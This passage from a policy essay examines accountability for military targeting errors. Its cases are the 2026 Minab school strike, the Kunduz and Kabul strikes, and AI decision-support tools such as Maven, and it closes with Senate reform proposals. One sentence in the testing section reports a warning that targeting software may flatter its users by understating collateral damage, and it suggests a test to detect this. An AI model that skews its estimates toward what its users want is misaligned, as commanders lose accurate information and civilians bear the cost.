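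Supporters of Israeli practice answer that such checks exist. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine published by an international association of Jewish lawyers, describes how legal advisers verify factual claims as well as the law. This would meet much of Dorsey and Bo's concern if the advisers use independent evidence. If they read only the file that the software helped to produce, the process would have the same weakness as the database check in Belgrade. In either case, a failure of precaution can make an attack unlawful even if no one is criminally responsible.

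### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Under international law, the acts of a state's armed forces count as its own, even when they exceed orders. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its forces do and requires it to pay compensation where appropriate.

This changes the market case, because the records officer, the analyst and the commander all act for the same state, so their failure to share what they know is the state's failure. A claimant could argue that the armed forces had not done everything feasible, because asking one of their own offices would have revealed the market. The state might reply that nobody could search every office before every attack, and that its mistake was reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that truly accidental harm does not violate the law, but warn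 that fast, automated targeting may gradually change what people regard as a reasonable mistake.

Knowledge can also be divided between states. If one coalition member supplies an outdated target folder and another drops the bomb, the attacker is still responsible for verifying the target itself. A state that assists another's unlawful act is generally responsible only if it knew the circumstances that made the act unlawful, so the supplier may not be liable for assistance if nobody there knew about the market. A private software company is not normally part of the state, so its knowledge of a fault does not automatically count as the army's. However, the army's failure to ask about known faults could count against the state.

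The main difficulty is finding a court that can hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it rejected Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members over the 1999 bombing because it lacked jurisdiction. Relatives of people killed at Serbia's state broadcaster in the same campaign went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2001 that the victims were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. National courts usually cannot judge a foreign state's military acts, because states have immunity from one another's courts.

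Compensation therefore often depends on diplomacy. After the embassy bombing, the United States apologised and agreed to pay China $28 million, plus $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. China had enough diplomatic influence to press for a settlement. The families of thirty market traders and shoppers might have no government able or willing to negotiate for them.

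## Tracing responsibility for a single strike

Victims' families usually need to know how a strike came about before they can seek compensation or a trial. A strike is traceable if investigators can reconstruct who entered the target in a database, what software did with the entry, who approved the attack and what each person could see at the time. Accountability also requires someone to explain those steps and face consequences for them.

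A detailed reconstruction of a strike does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable, and people can be held accountable without one. In August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul. Investigators reconstructed the strike almost minute by minute, but the Pentagon punished nobody. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers. Nobody ever settled how many civilians died, but within three months Germany's top general and the politician who had been defence minister at the time of the strike had both lost their posts over the handling of information about it. The army later promoted the colonel.

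### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Children were in class, because Saturday is a school day in Iran. According to Air Force Times, the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

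The evidence that the missile was American is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base that day. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

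The missile does not seem to have gone astray. *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026) found that the attack had also hit a health clinic and other buildings, in what looked like a precision strike on the whole military complex. United Nations investigators later rejected the idea that the school was collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring site. Somebody had apparently chosen the building as an aim point, so the mistake was in the target file.

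Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, but the categories listed (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. In September the UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old. The mission's figure is the best available, because it is recent, comes from neither government and is within one of the prosecutor's total. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

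### Old target data

The school building had once been part of the naval base but was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. By the time of the war, the school also had a website and active social media accounts.

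A building can stay in a target database through changes like these because nobody has to keep reviewing it. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* explained that specialised analysts designate targets years ahead, with several layers of oversight, but that a target may then go without review until commanders consider a strike.

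In this case, people inside the military apparently had the right information. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, says an analyst's note identified the building as a school, but the military missed the note. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence body, runs the target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. When asked about the flaws, the agency pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

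CNN reported in July that the target-development software had also issued warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's claim that the platform had built-in alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

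"Outdated intelligence" can therefore mean two different failures. If nobody noticed that the entry was old, the fault is spread over a decade of analysts and managers, most of whom never knew that anyone planned to attack Minab. If commanders saw a warning that the entry was old and went ahead, a few people made that choice within days or weeks. CNN's anonymous sources describe the second failure in addition to the first, and the Pentagon has published no document that would confirm or refute their account. But a US official who defended the inquiry to CNN also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, so it is hardly in dispute that the data was old and uncorrected.

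### What is known about AI's part

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target. Unnamed officials in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* had already said that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Comparing old and new satellite images could have revealed the walls and the entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison.

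The dates partly support the officials. If analysts listed the building while it still belonged to the base, they did so before Project Maven began in 2017, so no Maven algorithm could have generated the target.

That would not settle what happened in 2026. The databases hold far more entries than the United States could strike in a day, so someone or something had to select from them. Software might have placed the school high on a list, matched a missile to it or presented the old description without its date, or it might have done none of these. If a ranking tool moved a dormant entry onto the first day's list, the tool contributed to the deaths even though people wrote the description. Public sources do not show whether this happened.

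Software may also have affected the strike indirectly, by increasing the number of targets. Maven's supporters say it made more than 1,000 strikes possible on the first day. A force that could prepare only 100 targets might have had time to recheck each one, though it might also have rushed them.

If CNN's sources are right, the software's alerts were correct and people overrode them, which complicates the usual worry about automation bias. The officials who blamed human error would then be correct, but they spoke less than two weeks after the strike, before investigators had interviewed everyone involved.

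### The inquiry so far

The military knew almost at once that it had hit the site. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that staff finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. These stages, which check whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target, pointed to US responsibility. President Trump, who had blamed Iran, said on 9 March he was willing to live with whatever the report showed, according to PolitiFact.

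By 11 March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the investigation would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April. On 19 May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

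In early July, Central Command still held the report. According to Cohen's sources, it had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, and the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The sources called that omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They linked it to a third-stage review a year earlier that contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

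The US official who spoke to CNN gave a more innocent explanation. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, because an agency that might have had a role in the strike should not also examine it. The official also said the delay since April was due to the need to look further into long-standing failures. The first point has some merit, since the DIA runs the database that held the old entry. But it does not explain why the interviews had to stay secret from officers who were still planning strikes on Iran and could have learned from them.

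On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump had retreated from his position in March. He told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a "conclusive report" and suggested, without giving evidence, that pictures of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

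The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States committed war crimes when it struck Minab and a sports centre in Lamerd on a single day. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the mission thought US forces had acted recklessly. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. A force can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school, and the mission named the crime as an indiscriminate attack, which fits a reckless failure to check better than a wish to kill children.

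"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, and the mission cannot put anyone on trial. It wrote to the US government three times and received no reply, so it had to work without the target file. By early December 2026, nine months after the strike, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published its findings or disciplined anyone.

### From the missile back to the database

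An investigator with full access could work back from the launch, asking at each step what the people involved had relied on. The table lists what the records would have to show.

| Step | What a record would have to show | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Which unit fired, when, how many missiles and at what coordinates | The weapon was probably a Tomahawk; the number of missiles is unknown |
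| Approval | Who approved the target and which warnings they saw | Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings; no names |
| Damage estimate | What staff assumed about the building's use and occupants | Nothing |
| No-strike check | Which version of the list staff searched, and the result | Nothing reliable on whether the list included the school |
| Validation | The date of the newest image, and who confirmed the target | Possibly no comparison of images |
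| Database entry | Who created the entry, who changed it and who read the analyst's note | An old entry, and a note that somebody missed |

Investigators are unlikely to find much fault in the launch. A crew that fires a cruise missile typically works from coordinates and cannot see the target. Like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, the crew has little choice but to trust the people who prepared the file.

A "warning bypassed" log entry at the approval step could have several explanations. The commander may have read a warning about this building and dismissed it. The platform may have shown one general message for several hundred targets. Or staff may have switched off the alerts earlier, so that the commander saw a list without warnings. In the last case, the person most at fault could be several ranks below the person who approved the strike. Investigators would need to know what was on each screen,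 which they could not learn from a record of the final click.

If the file described the building as part of a naval base, the damage estimate would have covered only the neighbours, and the specialist who produced it could have followed the method correctly.

A failed no-strike check can have three causes. Analysts may never have added the school to the list, staff may not have searched the list, or somebody may have found the school there and overruled the result. Each points to a different office, and only the last would suggest that a person knew of the school and attacked anyway.

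The database entry is the hardest step to reconstruct because it is the oldest. Its author may have been right when writing it, so an investigator would question the people who had a duty to review it later and the manager who set the review schedule. The investigator would also want to know whether the software displayed the analyst's note with the target or stored it in a field that nobody opened. If the transfer between databases separated the note from the target, responsibility would extend to whoever designed or approved the transfer. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That may be right about the United States as a whole, but an investigator would need these records to identify which people failed.

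### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes show what happens when investigators do obtain the records. Both involved aircraft with advanced sensors, but people identified the targets without software comparable to Maven.

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. US Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages the following April. It described a long chain of errors:

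1. The aircraft took off early, without a full briefing and without the data that would have marked the hospital as protected.
2. Its data link failed in flight, so headquarters could not send the missing information.
3. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved away from their planned orbit.
4. From there, the coordinates of the real target, a government compound held by the Taliban, led the aiming system to an empty field.
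5. The crew looked for a building that matched the description they had received and settled on the hospital.
6. Just before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody connected them with the no-strike list.

MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack, but headquarters did not grasp the mistake until the gunship had stopped firing.

The report found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It suspended one officer from command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. It brought no criminal charges, and General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set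 aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry but did not get one.

Just Security compared two attacks on cars loaded with water jugs. The one in Kabul took place on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. Analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted each stop as part of a bomb plot. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

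The Pentagon's most senior officer at first called the strike "righteous". Central Command admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then reviewed the strike and found execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before launch, although Said considered this easy to miss at the time. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted advice from two senior commanders to punish nobody. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help to leave the country.

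| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 42 | 10 | 157, by the UN count |
| First official admission of error | 3 days | 19 days | No direct one by early July |
| Official findings | Redacted report after 7 months | Summary after 9 weeks | None published by early December |
| Discipline | 16 people | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Criminal charges | None | None | None |

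The two finished inquiries reached different results even though each found a series of mistakes by several people. One reason may be that the Kunduz strike involved clear departures from procedure, such as a missed briefing and a no-strike list that nobody consulted. The central fault in Kabul was an interpretation that the whole team came to share, which makes it harder to reprimand any one person.

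### Many errors and few penalties

Other evidence suggests that the Kabul outcome is more typical. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. The military had rejected many of the allegations, and short assessments are not designed to assign blame. Still, if individual penalties were common, some should appear in the assessments.

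Punishment seems more likely when one person's decision stands out. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, dropped a bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers on a night exercise in Afghanistan, after a controller had told him to hold fire. The air force reprimanded Schmidt for dereliction of duty and docked his pay. The victims' nationality probably mattered too, because Canada held its own inquiry and could press an ally for answers. The CIA disciplined some of its staff after the embassy bombing in Belgrade, which also involved a government with influence in Washington.

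These cases are too few and too prominent to establish a rule, but they suggest that when an American inquiry finds many small errors, criminal charges are very unlikely. Lesser penalties seem to depend on whether someone broke a clear procedure and whether anyone powerful wants an explanation.

The military has a serious argument for leniency. Someone who forgets a briefing in a hurried night operation does not deserve prison, and the scale of the disaster does not make the lapse worse. Fear of punishment also makes people hide mistakes. Civil aviation became safer partly by encouraging pilots to report their errors, and the US military separates its confidential accident investigations from those that can lead to discipline. On this view, getting a full and frank account from 30 people does more to protect other families than reprimanding one of those people.

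The argument depends on the institution learning from the account and giving it to those who were harmed. Central Command reportedly did neither with the Minab interviews, which the people planning new strikes could not read. The Associated Press also reports that senators accused the Pentagon of hollowing out an office that Congress had required it to set up to reduce civilian casualties. With fewer staff there, the military is less able to learn even from a thorough inquiry.

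AI could continue the pattern by adding contributors whose individual faults are small. Those at fault would include a modeller who chose unsuitable training images and an integrator who dropped a date field, as well as the analyst and the commander. Neither the modeller nor the integrator would have taken part in the strike itself, and a military disciplinary system has little authority over contractors. An inquiry could then find 20 failures instead of ten and still conclude that none justified a penalty.

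Minab does not yet show AI having that effect. On the present evidence, the division of work among people and databases was enough to cause the disaster, and secrecy has been enough to prevent anyone from answering for it. The reported warnings would make responsibility easier to trace, because a commander who bypasses an alert has made an identifiable decision. Such a decision would resemble the departures from procedure in Kunduz more than the shared misreading in Kabul. If the inquiry confirms the warnings and still no individual is penalised, complexity will be a poor explanation for the lack of a penalty.

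### Barisha and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Two smaller cases show how hard it is to establish AI's role even when reports say the military used it.

In October 2019 US special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a van nearby, killing two men and severely wounding a third. The survivor said they were civilians on their way home. The military said the van had shown hostile intent. NPR, the American public broadcaster, sued for the military's file, and the documents it obtained raised doubts about parts of the official account.

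The military reportedly used AI in the operation, but the public record doesn't show whether software was involved in the strike on the van. A program might have helped to find the compound days earlier and played no part when the van appeared in the dark. "AI was used in Barisha" would then be true without identifying who was responsible for the two deaths. A traceable record would have to connect a particular software output with the decision to fire.

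A strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, an Iraqi civilian, during the February 2024 attacks on Iraq and Syria. Central Command openly credited Maven software with a part in those attacks, but the military could not, or would not, say whether Maven had contributed to al-Rawi's death.

A relative of al-Rawi therefore cannot find out which mistake to complain about. If an algorithm proposed the site, the family could ask about its error rate and about the analyst who checked its work. If people found the site unaided, the family would need to ask about the intelligence and the damage estimate instead. Without the record, the family also can't tell whether the software was at fault, and a hidden fault could recur elsewhere.

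### What logs could show, and who can get them

Digital targeting could still make responsibility easier to assign than it was in Kunduz, where investigators had to combine recordings with the memories of tired people who knew their careers were at risk. A well-designed platform can record what each person saw, what the software recommended and who dismissed an alert. The account of bypassed warnings in Minab is possible only because the platform issued them, whereas a colleague's spoken doubts might have left no record.

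Logs could also protect people from unfair blame. An analyst could prove they had reported that a building was a school, and a validator could prove they had asked for a new image and not received one. In the Belgrade case, a time-stamped message would have shown where the intelligence officer's doubts about the target's location stopped being passed on, which would have made it harder to blame whoever was nearest to the launch.

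Logs have limits as evidence. A log can show that an officer opened an image for 12 seconds but not that he recognised a playground in it. If four people share a login, the log will not show which of them dismissed an alert. An update can change how software ranks targets, so investigators need the version used on the day of the strike and the data it received. Without both, they may rerun the case months later and get a different recommendation.

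The larger obstacle is access to records and findings. Within the military, an appointed investigator can normally order staff to hand over records, but then submits the report to a commander, who may control what happens to it. The Minab investigator came from outside Central Command, but the report went to Central Command, which had run the campaign and could delay the findings. An inspector general, as in the Kabul case, is more independent but also works within the Pentagon.

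Congress can demand records and, if a committee agrees, issue a subpoena. A minority party can usually do little more than write letters, as about two dozen Democratic senators did in the summer of 2026. They asked for an unclassified account, which would tell the public what went wrong without revealing how the software works.

Journalists can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The New York Times obtained much of the Kabul investigation this way, but only in January 2023, 16 months after the strike, and with passages blacked out. The act exempts properly classified material, which includes most target files.

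Victims are in the weakest position to trace responsibility. American law bars most claims for damages over combat operations, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The payments after Kunduz and Kabul were voluntary, admitted no legal fault and gave recipients no right to see any files. Iran's government has nonetheless submitted evidence about Minab to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. State immunity will probably block the European cases.

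At the end of November, bereaved families and survivors testified in Tehran at the first hearing of a civil case (Press TV, *They never came home*, 2026). They could establish who died and what the explosion did to the school. The court may award damages, but it cannot make the Pentagon produce the database entry, the analyst's note or the record of who dismissed the warnings.

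## Ways to keep people answerable

The Tehran court cannot obtain the Pentagon's files, but an army can decide before a war what its staff must record, who must check it and who must explain it afterwards. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from May and June 2026 that contain many of the American ideas for doing this. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill draws on most of the six.

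### Named people for strikes and for data

When everyone in a chain can say somebody else was responsible, the obvious remedy is to name one person in advance. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make one commander legally accountable for each attack or "class of engagements". Staff could put the commander's name on the order in phase 4 of the targeting cycle, which would take almost no time because somebody already approves each strike. But allowing one name for a "class of engagements" would let a general answer for every attack on a whole category of target while knowing very little about any particular house.

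Each upstream dataset also needs a named owner, because putting a commander's name on the order does nothing about an old database entry like the one in Minab. The owner would decide who may add records, set a date on which each record lapses unless renewed, and have to answer analysts' warnings within a fixed time. This would mostly require more staff. If a force holds 50,000 target records and each needs an hour's review every year, the work would occupy about 30 full-time analysts. Requiring a review only when staff propose an attack would take less time, but those reviews would pile up at the start of a war. Schiff's requirement applies only to the engagement, and Just Security finds that the Senate bills do not deal with risks that AI introduces earlier in the process.

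Dataset owners also need the power to withdraw bad data. Without that power, the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame, which creates another moral crumple zone.

### Judgements reserved to people

Software can settle a question of law or policy while appearing only to report a fact. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that earlier military technology mostly carried out or informed human decisions, whereas AI makes the judgement itself. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements should remain human, before they fully integrate these systems. He focuses on whether a lawful strike is wise, because no fixed rule can settle that. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lose the help of local people who supply intelligence.

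Reserving a judgement for a person would mean that software may supply relevant facts but not the answer. For example, a program could estimate how many people are near a building, but the commander would have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive and write down the reasons before seeing any recommendation. This would take up the commander's time, which is scarcest in dynamic targeting.

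Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* rejects the common intuition that a human in the loop is more essential when the stakes are higher. In traffic management, people can see an error and revisit the decision, but in a crisis they must decide quickly on incomplete information. That is a good reason to make as many reserved judgements as possible during planning, when there is time to think, but a weaker reason to hand them to software, which has the same incomplete information.

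Governments have accepted the principle only in general terms. The Cove lists the American and British formulas alongside NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and none of the three identifies a judgement that software may not make. The Senate's draft defence bill is more specific about nuclear weapons and would prohibit using AI to launch them.

### Limits on each reviewer's workload

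Reserving a judgement for a person achieves little if that person has hundreds to make in a shift. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that more sensors and autonomous systems will require faster and more complex decisions, and that systems relying on people will perform worse as a result. In its June briefing, Human Rights Watch calls for the speed and scale of military AI to be kept within users' cognitive capacities.

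A limit would turn that aim into a staffing rule. If a command requires two reviewers to spend 30 minutes each on every serious candidate, one person can complete 16 reviews in an eight-hour shift.

| Reviewers on duty in a day | Targets they can clear |
|---:|---:|
| 40 | 320 |
| 80 | 640 |
| 125 | 1,000 |

A commander who wants 1,000 targets a day must therefore find 125 reviewers or accept fewer targets. Exercises with planted errors could show whether 30 minutes is the right figure. ARI's proposed five-second minimum would stop reflexive clicking but would put no practical limit on a reviewer's daily load.

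None of the Senate bills deals with pace, and Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist restrictions on it. Human Rights Watch argues that, legally, an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. If courts accepted that argument, commanders could have more reason to limit workloads, because a limit would also protect them by providing evidence that they had left time to verify targets.

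### Second checks from independent sources

An independent check during target development would need evidence that had not passed through the same database, translation or model as the first analyst's, such as a new image or a regional specialist's knowledge of the street. The reviewer would also record their own identification before seeing the first analyst's answer.

This measure probably takes the most time of all. A drone may need hours to reach the site, and meanwhile it cannot watch anything else. A mobile rocket launcher may leave before the drone arrives. An army could require two independent sources for every deliberate target but let a commander who gives a written reason waive the rule for a dynamic one.

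Some tools could supply part of such a check. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir's software shows an officer its detections of civilians passing through an area. The officer confirms or rejects them, and staff can then use the confirmed detections in the collateral damage check. This adds an independent check only if the detections come from sensors other than those used to nominate the target.

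The Pentagon has also reported a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, AskSage, that cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. If a check that took 100 minutes now takes three, staff can run it on many more targets, but the figure does not show how many civilians the check misses. According to Just Security, the Senate bills also leave open how much time, information and independence a human reviewer needs.

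### Records that keep uncertainty attached

A record designed to ensure that an analyst's doubts reach the commander would have several fields that later users could add to but not delete.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shed stores rockets |
| Sources | One intercepted message, phone records, two satellite images |
| Last checked | 14 months ago |
| Depends on | A machine translation that no linguist has read |
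| Confidence | 60 to 80 percent |
| Evidence against it would be | Farm workers using the shed every day |

The confidence figure depends on three claims that must all be true. Suppose the translation is 90 percent likely to be right, the identification of the caller 80 percent and the reading of the images 90 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 percent. Even if the errors are related, the chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent. It cannot exceed the 80 percent for the weakest claim, and it cannot fall below 60 percent because the chances of error (10, 20 and 10 percent) add up to 40. A commander learns much more from this range than from the word "confirmed".

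Filling in these fields takes analysts' time, and the percentages are only as reliable as the testing behind them. People would also learn to ignore warnings if there were too many. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would partly address this by sending uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security finds that the proposals give little guidance on which information investigators would need to reconstruct a decision that AI had influenced.

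### Testing before use

In early tests, the Maven system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, a drop that testing only in good weather would have missed.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow an autonomous weapon to be exempted from a ban only if its error rate is no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. Proving a low error rate takes many tests. If a system makes no mistakes in 150 representative cases, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 2 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. They may then have to repeat the tests for other climates, for cities and after each major update.

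The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by the European policy institute cep, reports that Ukraine uses real battlefield data to train targeting models in its Delta command system. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Schiff's bill would require tests in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence.

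Tests also need to include the people who will use the software. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a model which does well on a fixed benchmark may perform very differently when officers must process thousands of outputs in a hurry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support software may produce the answers its users want, for instance by understating collateral damage that would complicate the mission. Testers could check for this by requesting two damage estimates for the same building, one with a note that the commander is keen to strike it, and comparing the results.

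Proper testing can delay a system by months. Britain moved faster with Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system. According to Human Rights Watch, Britain awarded the contract in January 2025 and used a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. An exercise is a sensible place to try a prototype, but Human Rights Watch objects to armies using systems in combat before understanding how they behave.

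US policy already requires tests for autonomous weapons, and the Senate's draft would extend realistic testing and a review before fielding to AI used in targeting. AI companies' own tests are less useful here. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that companies decide whether a language model is safe enough to sell without relying on tests of compliance with international law or of military decision support.

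### Mandatory review after harm

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the earlier American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, which the United States called a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". Reviews are supposed to stop such errors from recurring. If reviews were mandatory, a credible report of civilian deaths would automatically start one, with a deadline. Reviewers from outside the command that carried out the strike would trace the target back to its first database entry, and they could suspend a faulty dataset or model before the review ended.

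The United States had begun to build something similar. CERL's *2024 CHMR AP Conference Report* (2025), from a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law, describes the Pentagon's action plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The plan created cells to assess reports of harm, officers to advise commanders and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons. The Pentagon has since dismantled much of this. Shoker and Dorsey, citing the Pentagon's report to Congress, write that the Center of Excellence's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

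Nine people could not review a large air campaign. Shoker and Dorsey report that Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. If those deaths came from 300 incidents, and each review took four people one month, the reviews would occupy 100 people for a year. That is a real expense, but most of the work comes after a strike, so it need not slow operations.

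Congress has shown more interest in recording technical faults than in reviewing civilian harm. Drafts from both chambers would create a system for reporting AI failures, but none of the Senate bills would require a review after AI contributed to civilian harm. Kelly's bill would, however, require the Pentagon by law to have an office for civilian harm. Human Rights Watch also wants victims to have accessible ways to obtain redress, which an internal review cannot provide unless somebody shares its findings with them.

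### Moratorium, redesign or proof

Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want a moratorium on states using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, and ensure that people make informed, deliberate decisions at a pace they can manage. The systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Their briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, because Human Rights Watch seeks a separate treaty on those.

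The words "the basis" are ambiguous. On a broad reading, the moratorium would cover any software that suggests a target, even if an analyst later finds other evidence. On a narrow reading, it would cover only targets that rest mainly on the software's output, and most armies would say they already comply. Human Rights Watch also demands immediate transparency, which is important because outsiders cannot otherwise tell how far an army relies on the software.

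Summers similarly accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it, using the technology to strengthen oversight as well as to speed up attacks, because he regards good oversight as a strategic advantage. He disagrees with Human Rights Watch mainly about what to do until the new safeguards work. If armies keep using the software while they redesign oversight, they will carry out many strikes under checks that both sides consider inadequate. A moratorium would avoid that, but it would also give up any protection that better software might offer civilians in the meantime. Nobody has published data good enough to compare the harm from each option.

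The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a comparison of decision support and autonomous weapons in which Blanchard and Bruun recommended policy responses for both. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by SIPRI's Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin, treats procurement as a point at which armies must secure commitments to responsible AI. Human Rights Watch cites this work. An army can demand logs, test results and a way to display uncertainty before it signs a contract, but afterwards it may depend on the supplier's goodwill.

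Shoker and Dorsey would require states to show, before deploying a system, that the people using it can still comply with the law. This resembles a moratorium applied one system at a time. They also argue that the "red lines" AI companies have drawn around fully autonomous weapons set a very low bar and distract from software the companies are already helping to build, which selects and prioritises targets for people to approve. A company can therefore gain a reputation for restraint while its model speeds up the work behind thousands of strikes.

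The companies' choice makes practical sense because a supplier can write a contract clause against weapons that fire without human involvement, but may have no way of knowing how long an officer spends reviewing a target on a classified system. It could still refuse to let its model nominate targets, or require tests before allowing it.

A single company also has limited influence, so any limit meant to cover the whole market has to come from governments. Just Security reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards Anthropic had proposed for its contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI. In June a Pentagon official said in a sworn court filing that a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work in the Iran war. The filing referred to more than 2,000 munitions sent to 2,000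 targets within 96 hours.

### The military cost of restraint

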